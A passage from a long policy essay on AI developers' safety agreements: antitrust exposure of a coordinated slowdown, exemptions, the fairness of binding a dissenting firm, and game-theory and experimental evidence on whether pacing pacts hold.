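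The alleged harm is also unusual. Subscription prices didn't rise, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning customers pay the same for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 less a month. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, which a court would triple to $360 million. To calculate the real figure, someone would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. The plaintiffs concede that the effect hasn't yet appeared in products, because the alleged agreement was only days old when they sued. That weakens their claim for damages more than their request to stop the agreement, since a court can act to prevent a threatened injury.

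The dispute has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, published 16 November 2026). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement. As of early October, the court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

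### Do developers need an exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would go further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. He was giving a personal opinion, and he worried that the combination would shield the leading companies from challengers. A month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees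 AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), so he may think there is a lot of competition to lose.

His predecessor, Lina Khan, says that existing laws cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also thinks existing law is flexible enough. He has offered to meet any frontier developer that has a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

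Felstead argues for an exemption because companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they aren't sure it is lawful. The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also copy the exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

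The officials are probably right that developers can share incident reports and design tests without an exemption. But the companies also asked to coordinate their pace, which existing law probably forbids. If a coordinated slowdown is necessary, the law has to change, but exempting an unnecessary one would mostly reduce competition. Felstead's amendment would at least make developers show which risk a pause addresses, though a developer who doubts the safety rules and one who believes in them might disagree about whether they had done so.

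New guidance would also do little about private lawsuits such as *Buist*. An agency can promise not to sue, and a judge may find its views persuasive, but only Congress can take away the subscribers' right to sue under federal law.

### Business review letters

Developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014, for example, it told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which firms could share information about cyberattacks.

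A favourable letter would help most with uncertain cases, such as a delay that applies only to a developer's own failed model. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so the developers would have to reveal the details before they began, and any work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already started is a poor candidate. The department can change its mind later, and its letter doesn't bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs.

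### When the government imposes the rule

The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed legislation would be lawful because federal law would require it, but the same wait could be an illegal restriction if the companies agreed to it privately.

Companies can also lobby together for such a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court protected joint lobbying even by companies hoping to hurt their competitors. The *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

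Informal government approval is much weaker protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised the officials to approve the scheme. So President Trump's support for the White House accord doesn't make every agreement under it lawful. But the accord sets no limit on speed, and most of its measures, such as auditors and internal controls, carry less legal risk.

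An industry body can get more protection from competition law if a government agency approves and actually supervises its rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for FINRA. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied immunity to North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practising dentists, because the state hadn't actively supervised the board's campaign against cheaper teeth-whitening services.

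### European law

European competition law is more explicit about technology than American law and more open to a defence. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit technical development. But it exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. Even a serious restriction can qualify in principle, so developers could make an argument that would be unavailable if an American court condemned their pact outright. They would have to prove all four conditions, though, and a speed limit covering every leading developer might fail the last.

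In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. AI developers would have a more sympathetic reason for limiting a technology, but they would still need to meet Europe's four conditions for an exemption, and that exemption wouldn't protect them from an American lawsuit.

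## Is it fair to hold a developer to a rule it disputes?

A shared rule can satisfy competition law and still be unfair to a company that has to follow it. The strength of the fifth developer's complaint about the virus test depends partly on how it came under the rule. It may have signed believing in the test and later changed its mind, signed despite its doubts, or never signed.

### Developers that signed

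A developer that has changed its mind still made a promise, and promises are useful mainly because they hold when the people who made them would rather not keep them. The other four developers may have delayed releases because they relied on it. If a trial has since shown that high-scoring models don't help novices, the developer can fairly ask the others to amend the rule, and they owe it an answer. In the meantime, it should keep running the test. Its promise weakens with time, though. A company that agreed to test its 2026 models hasn't clearly agreed to use the same questions on whatever it builds in 2030, which is a reason to give such promises an end date.

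A developer that already doubted the test when it signed has less reason to complain, because it got the deal it expected. The main exception is a developer that signed under pressure. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, points out that extorted promises don't bind because they aren't made voluntarily. A government that says it will ask the legislature for a law if the developer doesn't sign is bargaining, but one that threatens to block a company's exports unless it signs a "voluntary" pledge comes much closer to extortion.

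### Developers that never signed

Consent can't justify binding a developer that refused. Meta is in this position in Europe, where the AI Act applies to it although it rejected the code of practice. Other companies could be in the same position if Congress adopted Amodei's five principles, which would cover every frontier developer. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

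One possible justification is that the law has authority of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains that philosophers usually think of the duty to obey the law as content-independent. If there is such a duty, the developer has a moral reason to run the virus test because the law requires it, whatever the developer thinks of the test. Other reasons can outweigh this one, for example if the test is dangerous.

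Some philosophers deny that there is a general duty to obey the law. Robert Paul Wolff argued that people have a primary obligation to act on their own judgement, so nobody can owe general obedience to a law unless everyone has approved it. His critics reply that his argument would also rule out promises and contracts. Wolff was writing about people, and his argument seems weaker still for a company, which exists only because the law lets people create it.

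### What developers owe one another

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a source of obligation that doesn't require a signed agreement. He argued that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. In 1964 John Rawls developed this into what he called the duty of fair play. It applies when a scheme is just and benefits everyone, cooperation requires some sacrifice, and people could enjoy the benefits without cooperating. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme has to do their part.

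Applying Hart and Rawls's principle to the virus test is an extrapolation, since they weren't discussing AI companies, but the situation is similar. If the numbers in the two-firm example hold for five firms, the fifth developer saves 20 because the other four run the test, and another 6 by not running it itself.

Robert Nozick objected that people can't create obligations for others just by giving them things. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system that broadcasts music and entertainment, and each adult is supposed to spend a day running it. Nozick thought somebody who had merely enjoyed the broadcasts didn't owe the others a day.

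Simmons responds by distinguishing between accepting a benefit and merely receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnapped him and injected him with a drug that made him stronger and more intelligent, he would have benefited without accepting anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* contrasts Nozick's neighbour, who couldn't avoid the broadcasts without great inconvenience, with somebody who refuses to join a scheme for a public well but goes out of his way to fetch water from it. Fair play can bind the person who takes the water, but not the neighbour.

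The fifth developer is more like the neighbour. If it is wrong and the others' tests do make it safer, it never asked for the lower chance of accidents and can't opt out of it. (Simmons mentions a looser condition, under which a person accepts a benefit just by not actively trying to avoid it. Nearly every developer meets that condition.) If the developer is right, the others' tests haven't made it any safer, so it has no safety benefit to reciprocate. Klosko, who defends the principle, acknowledges a more general version of this problem in *Fairness obligations and non acceptance of benefits*, which is that if fair play requires acceptance, it can't bind everybody when many people don't want the benefit.

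One of Simmons's own examples seems to help the other four developers more. A community bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would be fine even if only half the members obeyed. Simmons thinks a member who waters anyway is acting unfairly. But the ban does maintain the water pressure, even if it is stricter than necessary, whereas the fifth developer's complaint is that the virus test achieves nothing.

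However, the developer may gain something else from the others' restraint. In the two-firm example, a firm that skips the test takes 5 in business from a rival that runs it. This gain doesn't depend on whether the test prevents accidents, and the firm wants it and works to get it, like the person who fetches water from the well. It is debatable whether the customers gained count as a benefit of the scheme, since the scheme exists for another purpose. If they do count, the developer owes the others something narrower than running the test, and could meet that obligation by waiting as long as they do before releasing its model.

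Simmons also thinks that someone who gets a small share of the benefits should bear only a small share of the burdens. Suppose the doubter and the believer from the earlier example, who expect to save 4 and 10 if both run the test, split the total cost of 12 in the same proportion. The doubter then pays about 3.4 and the believer about 8.6, and each expects to save more than it pays. But Simmons means the benefits people actually get, not those they expect. If the test protects both firms equally, the doubter can't use his principle to justify paying less than the believer.

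### What developers owe everyone else

The people whom an accident would hurt have a more direct claim than rival developers, because they bear the risk without earning anything from the model. Suppose an accident costs them 200 and each of two firms 100. A test that costs 6 and lowers the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points would then save everyone together an expected 20. It would be worth requiring even if there were only a 30 percent chance that it worked. A developer may believe that chance is zero, but its belief doesn't give it the right to decide how much risk strangers should run.

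This seems a better argument than fair play for binding a developer that never signed, because it applies even if the developer has accepted nothing from its rivals. It still depends on some chance that the test works, since outsiders have a claim to protection and a test that certainly does nothing doesn't protect them. Outsiders may also want the medical treatments that a slower industry would deliver later, so they might not support every rule made in their name. An elected legislature can weigh those interests with more authority than a committee of AI companies.

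### Rules that suit the leading companies

A developer could accept all of this and still object to who wrote the rule. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which his company supported, protected smaller firms through its revenue threshold.

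That is a good reply for very small companies, but it doesn't help a challenger that has just passed the threshold and competes with a company many times its size.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition. He notes that Anthropic wasn't worried enough to delay going public. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make every company adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already has. In the two-firm example, a firm that already runs the virus test pays nothing extra under a rule that costs its rival 6.

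Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Banks have supervisors on their premises because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there.

Some of this criticism is now less persuasive. Anthropic has since required its evaluators to be financially independent of it, and Amodei's November proposals would let public authorities stop a model. Evaluators could still hope for a job at Anthropic, although a waiting period before they could join the company would help.

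A company's motive is also hard to infer when it supports a rule that matches what it already does. Whether it wanted to spread a good practice or burden its rivals, it would adopt the practice and then ask for a law. Support for rules that would hurt the company is better evidence of sincerity.

Limits on pace provide such a test, because some protect the leader and others don't. Suppose two developers improve their models at the same rate and one is six months ahead. A rule that halves everyone's speed doubles the lead to a year. A ceiling on ability shortens the lead, because the leader reaches it first and must wait while the other catches up. OpenAI's proposed thresholds and the last of Amodei's five principles work more like ceilings, so they could set the leader back more than anyone else. But a developer can pass these ceilings once it shows that its safeguards are good enough. A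 leader that can do this sooner than its rivals, or has helped to define "good enough", may keep its advantage.

### Equal rules, equal burdens or equal risk?

Many of the costs of a safety test are fixed, so they weigh more on a small firm. Suppose a large developer has revenue of 600 and a small one has revenue of 60. Without precautions, the large firm has an 8 percent chance of causing an accident. The small firm's model is less capable, so its chance is 6 percent. The full virus test costs 6 and lowers the chance by 5 points, and a firm can also buy a smaller version that costs 1.2 per point. Three ideas of fairness then lead to different results:

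| What is equal | Large firm pays | Small firm pays | Large firm's remaining risk | Small firm's remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule: both run the full test | 6 (1% of revenue) | 6 (10%) | 3% | 1% |
| The burden: both spend 1% of revenue | 6 (1%) | 0.6 (1%) | 3% | 5.5% |
| The risk: both get down to 3% | 6 (1%) | 3.6 (6%) | 3% | 3% |

Under equal rules, the small firm pays ten times the share of revenue that its rival pays, and ends up safer than its rival. Under equal burdens, the public is left with most of the small firm's risk. Equal risk looks the fairest to outsiders, since an accident hurts them just as much whichever company causes it. But equal risk isn't always easier on the small firm, which would have to pay the full 6 if its model were as dangerous as the large firm's.

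With a subsidy, a firm can do more testing than it pays for. If the government or the large firm covered 3 of the small firm's 3.6 in testing costs, the small firm would spend 1 percent of its revenue and still reduce its risk to 3 percent.

A developer that doubts the test lowers risk wouldn't accept the last two columns. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test and how much it spent, but a rule based on equal risk needs an estimate of how much the test lowers risk, which is what the developer disputes.

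### Two experiments on choosing rules

Economists have studied whether people follow a rule more readily if they chose it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, put 276 Brown University undergraduates into groups of four to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with partners changing within each group. Two students who cooperated earned 50 points each, but a student who defected against a cooperating partner earned 60. Each group then voted on a fine that would lower the 60 to 48, which is less than the student would earn by cooperating.

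The computer followed some groups' votes and overrode others, in which case it imposed the fine or left it out at random. It told the students which had happened. This made it possible to compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether their group had chosen it. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round with the fine in place:

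| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who voted for it | 82% of 55 | 58% of 33 |
| Students who voted against it | 41% of 17 | 42% of 31 |

The vote made a big difference to the fine's supporters but none to its opponents, who are the closest match for the fifth developer. Over all ten rounds with the fine, however, opponents did cooperate more if their group had chosen it (44 percent versus 26). Dal Bó and colleagues attribute this partly to their meeting more cooperative partners. A vote may therefore increase doubters' cooperation indirectly, by making everyone else more reliable. The evidence on opponents is thin, though, because only five of the 17 students had actually lost a vote. The other twelve were in groups that had split two against two, where the computer broke the tie.

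Later results are mixed. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei confirmed the effect in the 2010 data but found none in a new experiment in which students did real work and their pay didn't depend on what others did. But in another experiment with real work, described in *Disincentives from Redistribution*, Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran found that a redistributive tax discouraged work substantially less when people had accepted it in a vote.

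*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied whether people will bind themselves while someone else stays free. Its 164 participants in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or put into a common pot, and in one version each point in the pot paid each of the four players 0.4 points. Some groups could create a scheme that made its members contribute all 20 points. Players first said whether they were willing to join. The scheme took effect only if all the willing players then approved it, and players outside it could still choose how much to contribute.

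With three members, each earned about 23 points, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed, but an outsider who contributed nothing earned 44. When three players were willing, they created the scheme 23 percent of the time. When all four were willing, they created it 69 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent in the last five rounds. In a version with a higher return from the pot, the rates were 37 percent with three willing players and 91 percent with four.

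Some players apparently gave up money to avoid enriching a free rider. Because approval had to be unanimous, the group results exaggerate how many did so. If each of three players independently approves 61 percent of the time, all three approve in only 23 percent of cases. So most individual players may have been willing to go ahead without the fourth.

In the five-developer example, four firms that run the test without the fifth each save 20 and pay 6. Even if each also loses 5 in business to the fifth, it has a net gain of 9. The Amsterdam results suggest that the four might refuse anyway, so binding the fifth could be necessary to get them to join. Making the rule less demanding might also help. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few players joined a coalition that required members to do everything in their joint interest.

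Students in a laboratory are only a rough guide to AI companies. American Economic Association coverage of research by Snowberg and Yariv reports that campus experiments are generally reliable for broad insights into human behaviour, but those insights are about individuals. A company's directors answer to shareholders, who may object if resentment leads the company to turn down a gain of 9. But the few frontier developers have leaders who know one another, so the small groups may be realistic. Kessler and Vesterlund argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that for most studies only the direction of an effect needs to carry over to the real world, not its size. The 82 and 58 percent figures should not be used as forecasts for developers.

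The students' disagreements also differed from the fifth developer's, because everybody in both experiments could see the payoffs, whereas a doubting developer thinks the payoff table itself is wrong. The 47 percent of Brown students who voted against the fine may have expected their partners to defect anyway, or may have misunderstood the game, since students with higher maths scores were more likely to support the fine. Neither experiment shows how people behave when they have to follow a rule whose effects they dispute. The Amsterdam scheme also bound its members automatically, so it doesn't show whether they would have kept their word.

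### Giving the doubter a hearing

Adopting a rule by vote makes it only slightly harder to enforce, as long as the developers who voted against it have to comply. But supporters may weaken the rule beforehand to win a majority. A vote among developers also leaves out the people who bear the risk, so they would need their own seats or a legislature to act for them.

Rule-makers can publish their reasons, reply to each serious objection, and say what evidence would make them drop the rule. American agencies generally have to respond to significant public comments when they make rules, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. This requirement protects a sincere doubter from a careless regulator, but it also gives a company that merely dislikes the cost grounds to sue. Publishing the full reasons for the virus test might help an attacker, so the most sensitive ones could go only to the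 developers and a reviewing court.

An appeal lets somebody independent decide whether a developer's objection is sound. How much harm appeals do depends mainly on whether the rule still applies during the case. In the two-firm example, skipping the test is worth 6 to a firm that believes in it and 11 to one that thinks it does nothing, so both would have a reason to appeal if filing suspended the rule. A developer that releases a model every six months could then avoid the test at least once during a nine-month case. It is safer to make the developer comply first and compensate it if it wins, unless it claims that the test is itself dangerous. Appeals also need deadlines, because political institutions can be slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

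Equivalent compliance fits fair play, since a developer can do its share in a different way from everyone else. It is harder to enforce than a fixed test, because an inspector has to judge whether the other method is as good. One solution is to make the developer run both methods the first time. If the required test costs 6 and the developer's own method costs 3, it pays 9 for the first release, 3 more than under the rule alone. It saves 3 on every later release, so it breaks even on the second. A developer that trusted its own method would probably accept these terms.

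Some rules leave no room for alternatives. *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* gives the example of a driver who thinks it is more efficient to keep left but has to keep right because the government says so. Scoring a model's cheating attempts may be similar, because developers can compare their results only if they all use the same method.

Size or capability thresholds reduce the cost of a rule for small firms, but they don't address the fifth developer's doubts, since any sensible threshold would still cover it. Size thresholds are easier to check than capability thresholds, but they are worse at identifying dangerous models. Any fixed threshold also gives a company a reason to stay just below it. Regulators could use computing power to decide which developers must report on their models, and capability to decide which models need the full test. A small firm with a dangerous model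 would then have to run the test, and might need help paying for it.

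## Would such an agreement last?

A developer that runs the virus test before one release will have the same reason to skip it before the next. If the two firms in the numerical example faced this choice only once, both would skip the test. But developers release models repeatedly, so a firm that skips the test has to consider what its rival will do next time.

### When the threat of ending the pact is enough

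Suppose each firm runs the test until it learns that the other has skipped it, and then never runs it again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let T be the 10 a firm gets by skipping alone, R the 4 it gets if both comply, and P the 0 it gets if neither does. A round is one model release, and δ is how much a firm values the next round relative to the present one. Always complying is worth R/(1 − δ), because the firm gets R now, δR next time, δ²R the time after that, and so on. Skipping is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

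δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For two firms that believe in the test, the threat is enough if each values the next round at least 0.6 times as much as the present one.

Even a patient firm can have a low δ, because there may not be a next round. If releases are six months apart, a firm might value profit from the next release at 0.95 of the same profit today. If it also thinks there is a 35 percent chance that someone will win the race before then, its δ falls to about 0.62, which is only just enough to sustain the agreement.

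The threat doesn't work on a firm that doubts the test and has signed up to nothing else, because it would welcome the end of the pact. The package of two rules, each of which one firm believes in and the other doubts, gives each firm a payoff of 2. But a firm that skips both rules gets 10 on the one it believes in and 7 on the one it doubts (2 because its rival's compliance still makes it a little safer, and 5 in business). T is now 17 and R is 2, so δ has to be at least 15/17, or about 0.88. An 8 percent chance that the race ends before the next round would be enough to break the package for the patient firm.

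So the deal that persuades the doubter to sign is harder to keep. It has two rules, and a firm that breaks only the one it doubts still ends the pact, so it may as well break both. A firm that was barely persuaded to sign also has little to lose if the pact ends. Paying the doubter 3 to run the test has the same weakness. Each firm then gets 1 per round, but the believer could get 10 by skipping the test and keeping its money, which raises the required δ to 0.9.

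Slow detection makes the agreement harder to sustain. If a firm can skip the test for two rounds before its rival notices, the square of δ has to reach the threshold. Two believers then need a δ of about 0.77, and the package needs 0.94.

### How large a fine?

If the firms don't value the future enough, they need a penalty that works in a single round. The expected penalty has to cover the cost of the test and the competitive gain, less the safety the firm gives up:

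c + d − eL

| What the firm thinks the test does | Gain from skipping once | Fine needed if auditors detect half of breaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowers the risk by 5 points | 6 | 12 |
| Lowers the risk by 2 points | 9 | 18 |
| Nothing | 11 | 22 |

The parties can't observe each other's real estimates, so the simplest solution is to set the fine high enough to deter the most doubtful firm. With a fine of 22, a firm that complies pays nothing unless an auditor wrongly finds a breach.

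A smaller fine can still support the threat of ending the pact. In the package, an expected fine of 9 lowers the gain from breaking both rules from 17 to 8, which reduces the required δ from 0.88 to 0.75.

If the prize for winning the race is big enough, no fine will deter a firm from breaking the rules. Suppose skipping the test raises a firm's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, and winning is worth a million units. Skipping is then worth 10,000, so if auditors detect half of breaches, the fine would have to be more than 20,000. A firm worth 5,000 can't pay that. It could pay out of the prize if it won, but a company that powerful might be able to refuse. An order to stop training is a better deterrent in this case because it takes away the firm's lead, provided somebody notices the breach in time.

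### Pacing without an enforcer

Under the grim trigger, every round is the same, but in a real race the threat's strength depends on who is ahead and how far capabilities have outrun safety research. Fudenberg and Koh model both factors. In their "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader may race until it is some distance past the level that safety research can handle, and then it pauses until its rival or the research catches up. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

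The leader slows down but the follower doesn't, because the leader is waiting for the follower, and a slow follower would make waiting less attractive.

If capabilities are already far beyond safety research, the leader will race forever rather than wait. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing models, so the leader would give up a long period of growth and still face much of the risk. This is a reason to agree on a pace early, since the same two firms might keep to a pact now but not after another year of racing.

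Whether pacing is self-enforcing depends on how the danger compares with the profits the firms give up. The lower of the two thresholds in this model, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra growth in each firm's profits when both race instead of pacing together. With the numbers used earlier (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), it is 0.5. If the unit of time is a year, that corresponds to a 39 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing, and the firms race if the chance is lower. The figure depends on made-up numbers, but an industry with fast-growing profits will restrain itself only when the danger is high.

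A firm that doubts the value of extra time would set g lower, because it thinks safety research progresses slowly. At g = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. Even if both firms put the danger of racing at 0.75, the doubter would want to race, while the firm that values extra time would want to pace.

Once the danger passes the lower threshold, a grim trigger can hold the firms to the pace, because each knows that the other will race forever after a breach. But racing remains an equilibrium until the danger reaches the upper threshold, so the firms need some way to settle on pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival will race regardless would be only about 1.5 percent worse off if it slowed down than if it raced, but that is enough to make it race.

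To measure how much hidden progress weakens the threat, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see only the models its rival has already deployed. With the numbers above, a constant danger and a discount rate of 3 a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing survives:

| Danger while racing | Chance of disaster in a year | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 45% | 1 month |
| 0.75 | 53% | 3 months |
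| 0.9 | 59% | 7 months |
| 1 or more | 63% or more | Any |

A discount rate of 3 is very high, since it makes a profit made a year from now worth only 5 percent of the same profit today. At a rate of 1.5, the three months become more than seven. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

A stable agreement may still be unsafe, though. Under some conditions, both firms do better by taking turns to race ahead of safety research than by keeping pace with it. They would therefore keep to an agreement to take turns, and the public would bear the risk.

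### A pledge that developers may refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add penalties but let developers decide whether to expose themselves to them. Two developers race for a large prize. A careless one moves s times as fast as a careful one, but with some probability it suffers a disaster and loses everything. If s is 1.5, there are three possibilities:

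- If the chance of disaster is below 33 percent (1 − 1/s), the pair do better when both are careless.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they do better when both are careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- Above 78 percent (1 − 1/(3s)), careful developers win without any help.

Before the race, each developer can pledge to be careful, and the pledge binds only if both make it. If a developer then breaks the pledge, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A rival that imposes the penalty can slow itself down too. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to pledge, but refusing doesn't bring the advantage of racing against a careful rival, because the developer that was willing to pledge then becomes careless too.

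Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever does well. When the danger is low, players who openly refuse to sign the pledge come to dominate. Strong penalties on everybody would have suppressed their risk-taking. When the danger is moderate, the pledge reduces carelessness, especially if punishing a cheat slows the punisher only a little. If it slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players sign the pledge and break it.

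This seems to suit doubting developers, since they can stay out if they think the risk is low. But "better" here means better for the two developers. A 30 percent chance of disaster falls in the range where Han and colleagues want to allow carelessness, and people outside the companies would surely disagree. The players also learn which strategy works by watching many races, whereas frontier developers may have only one to learn from.

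In both models, developers should make their restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint, and firms that see little danger will race. When the danger is moderate, Han and colleagues consider penalties essential, while Fudenberg and Koh think the threat of racing can be enough. They differ mostly because developers in Han and colleagues' model, as in Gan's, choose one strategy for the whole race. If a single undetected sprint could decide the real race, developers would have no time to retaliate, and the case for penalties would be stronger. Another difference is that a disaster ends both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model but only the careless developer's in Han and colleagues' model, which gives developers there one less reason to care how a rival behaves.

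### Why coalitions shrink

Both models have only two firms. With five, a firm can leave the pact and hope that the rest will carry on without it. Suppose each firm that runs the test saves every firm 5, including itself, and pays 6. Leaving aside any business that outsiders take from members, the payoffs are:

| Firms in the pact | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
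| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 19 | – | 20 |

A member of a pact of three, four or five gains 1 by leaving, because the others still do better by continuing to run the test. If one member of a pact of two left, the other would lose 1 by running the test alone, so it would stop, and the firm that left would get nothing. The pact therefore shrinks to two members. The five firms then get 38 in total, compared with 95 if all had stayed.

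In 1983, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark called a price cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties in 1994 and found that they tend to attract many countries only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

Competition between the firms can make the stable pact larger. If each member also loses 5 in business whenever any firm stays outside, the pact needs three members, rather than two, to be worthwhile. Each of the three stays because the pact would collapse if it left.

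Requiring a minimum number of participants uses the same principle. If the pact takes effect only when all five firms sign, a firm that refuses gets 0 instead of 20, so each believer prefers to sign and get 19. But this gives every firm a veto. If the fifth developer thinks the test does nothing, it expects to lose 6 by signing, and its refusal would leave the other four with 0. With a minimum of four, the believers could go ahead without it. The best minimum is therefore the number of firms that really want the rule, which may be hard to find out because each of them would rather stay out while the others sign.

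The members' threat to abandon the pact if a firm refuses to join must also be credible. If the fifth firm refuses, the other four would each give up 14 by abandoning the pact, so they will be tempted to drop the minimum instead. In the Amsterdam experiment, however, groups of three often rejected a profitable scheme that would have let the fourth player free-ride, which gives the threat some credibility.

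Another way to keep a pact together is to give members something outsiders don't get. In the example, a benefit worth slightly more than 1 would bring in the last believer, but a developer that thinks the test does nothing would need more than 6. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both methods. At least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption had to ratify it before it took effect, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If AI developers privately agreed to similar trade restrictions, courts might treat them as a boycott, but a government could choose to buy only from members.

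### Developers beyond the pact's reach

Some outsiders won't respond to such incentives. An American pact would have little influence over a Chinese developer, and nobody can recall an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) after its release. Such outsiders, like a careless rival, matter more for rules against helping users make a virus than for rules that keep a company's own agents under control.

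How long a limit on pace would last depends mostly on the size of the members' lead. If an outsider is six months behind and continues at full speed while the members move at half speed, it catches up in twelve months, or in six if the members stop completely. In practice it may take longer, because developers that follow the leaders can copy their research, and there will be less to copy if the leaders slow down.

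An outsider that catches up doesn't necessarily end the pact. In the pacing profile, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then both firms slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the rival has to be willing to slow down once it has caught up. If the members doubt that, they will want the right to speed up again when an outsider gets close. In that case, an independent evaluator should measure the gap, since every member would benefit from a finding that it had closed.

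### Promises with and without penalties

People in experiments often keep promises that the simplest models predict they will break. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared promises alone, penalties alone, and the two together. Groups of eight shared a resource that became less productive when overused, and each person decided how many tokens to invest in it. A group did best by investing 36 tokens in total, while standard theory predicted 64. Without communication, the groups invested more than 64.

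When people could talk face to face between rounds, they agreed on lower investments and mostly kept to them, although nothing enforced their promises. Other groups couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine a member. They fined one another so much that the cost substantially reduced what they had left. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the possible maximum even after paying for the fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication worked better than penalties in a later experiment by Ostrom and others, set in a computer-simulated world.

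Frontier developers have the advantage of being few enough to talk in one room. But competition law makes it risky for them to discuss pace, so a government official with legal authority for the talks may need to join them. The participants in the experiments also knew how overuse hurt them, so the experiments tested whether people keep promises they would profit from breaking, but not promises they have come to think pointless.

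### Clauses that let a pact change

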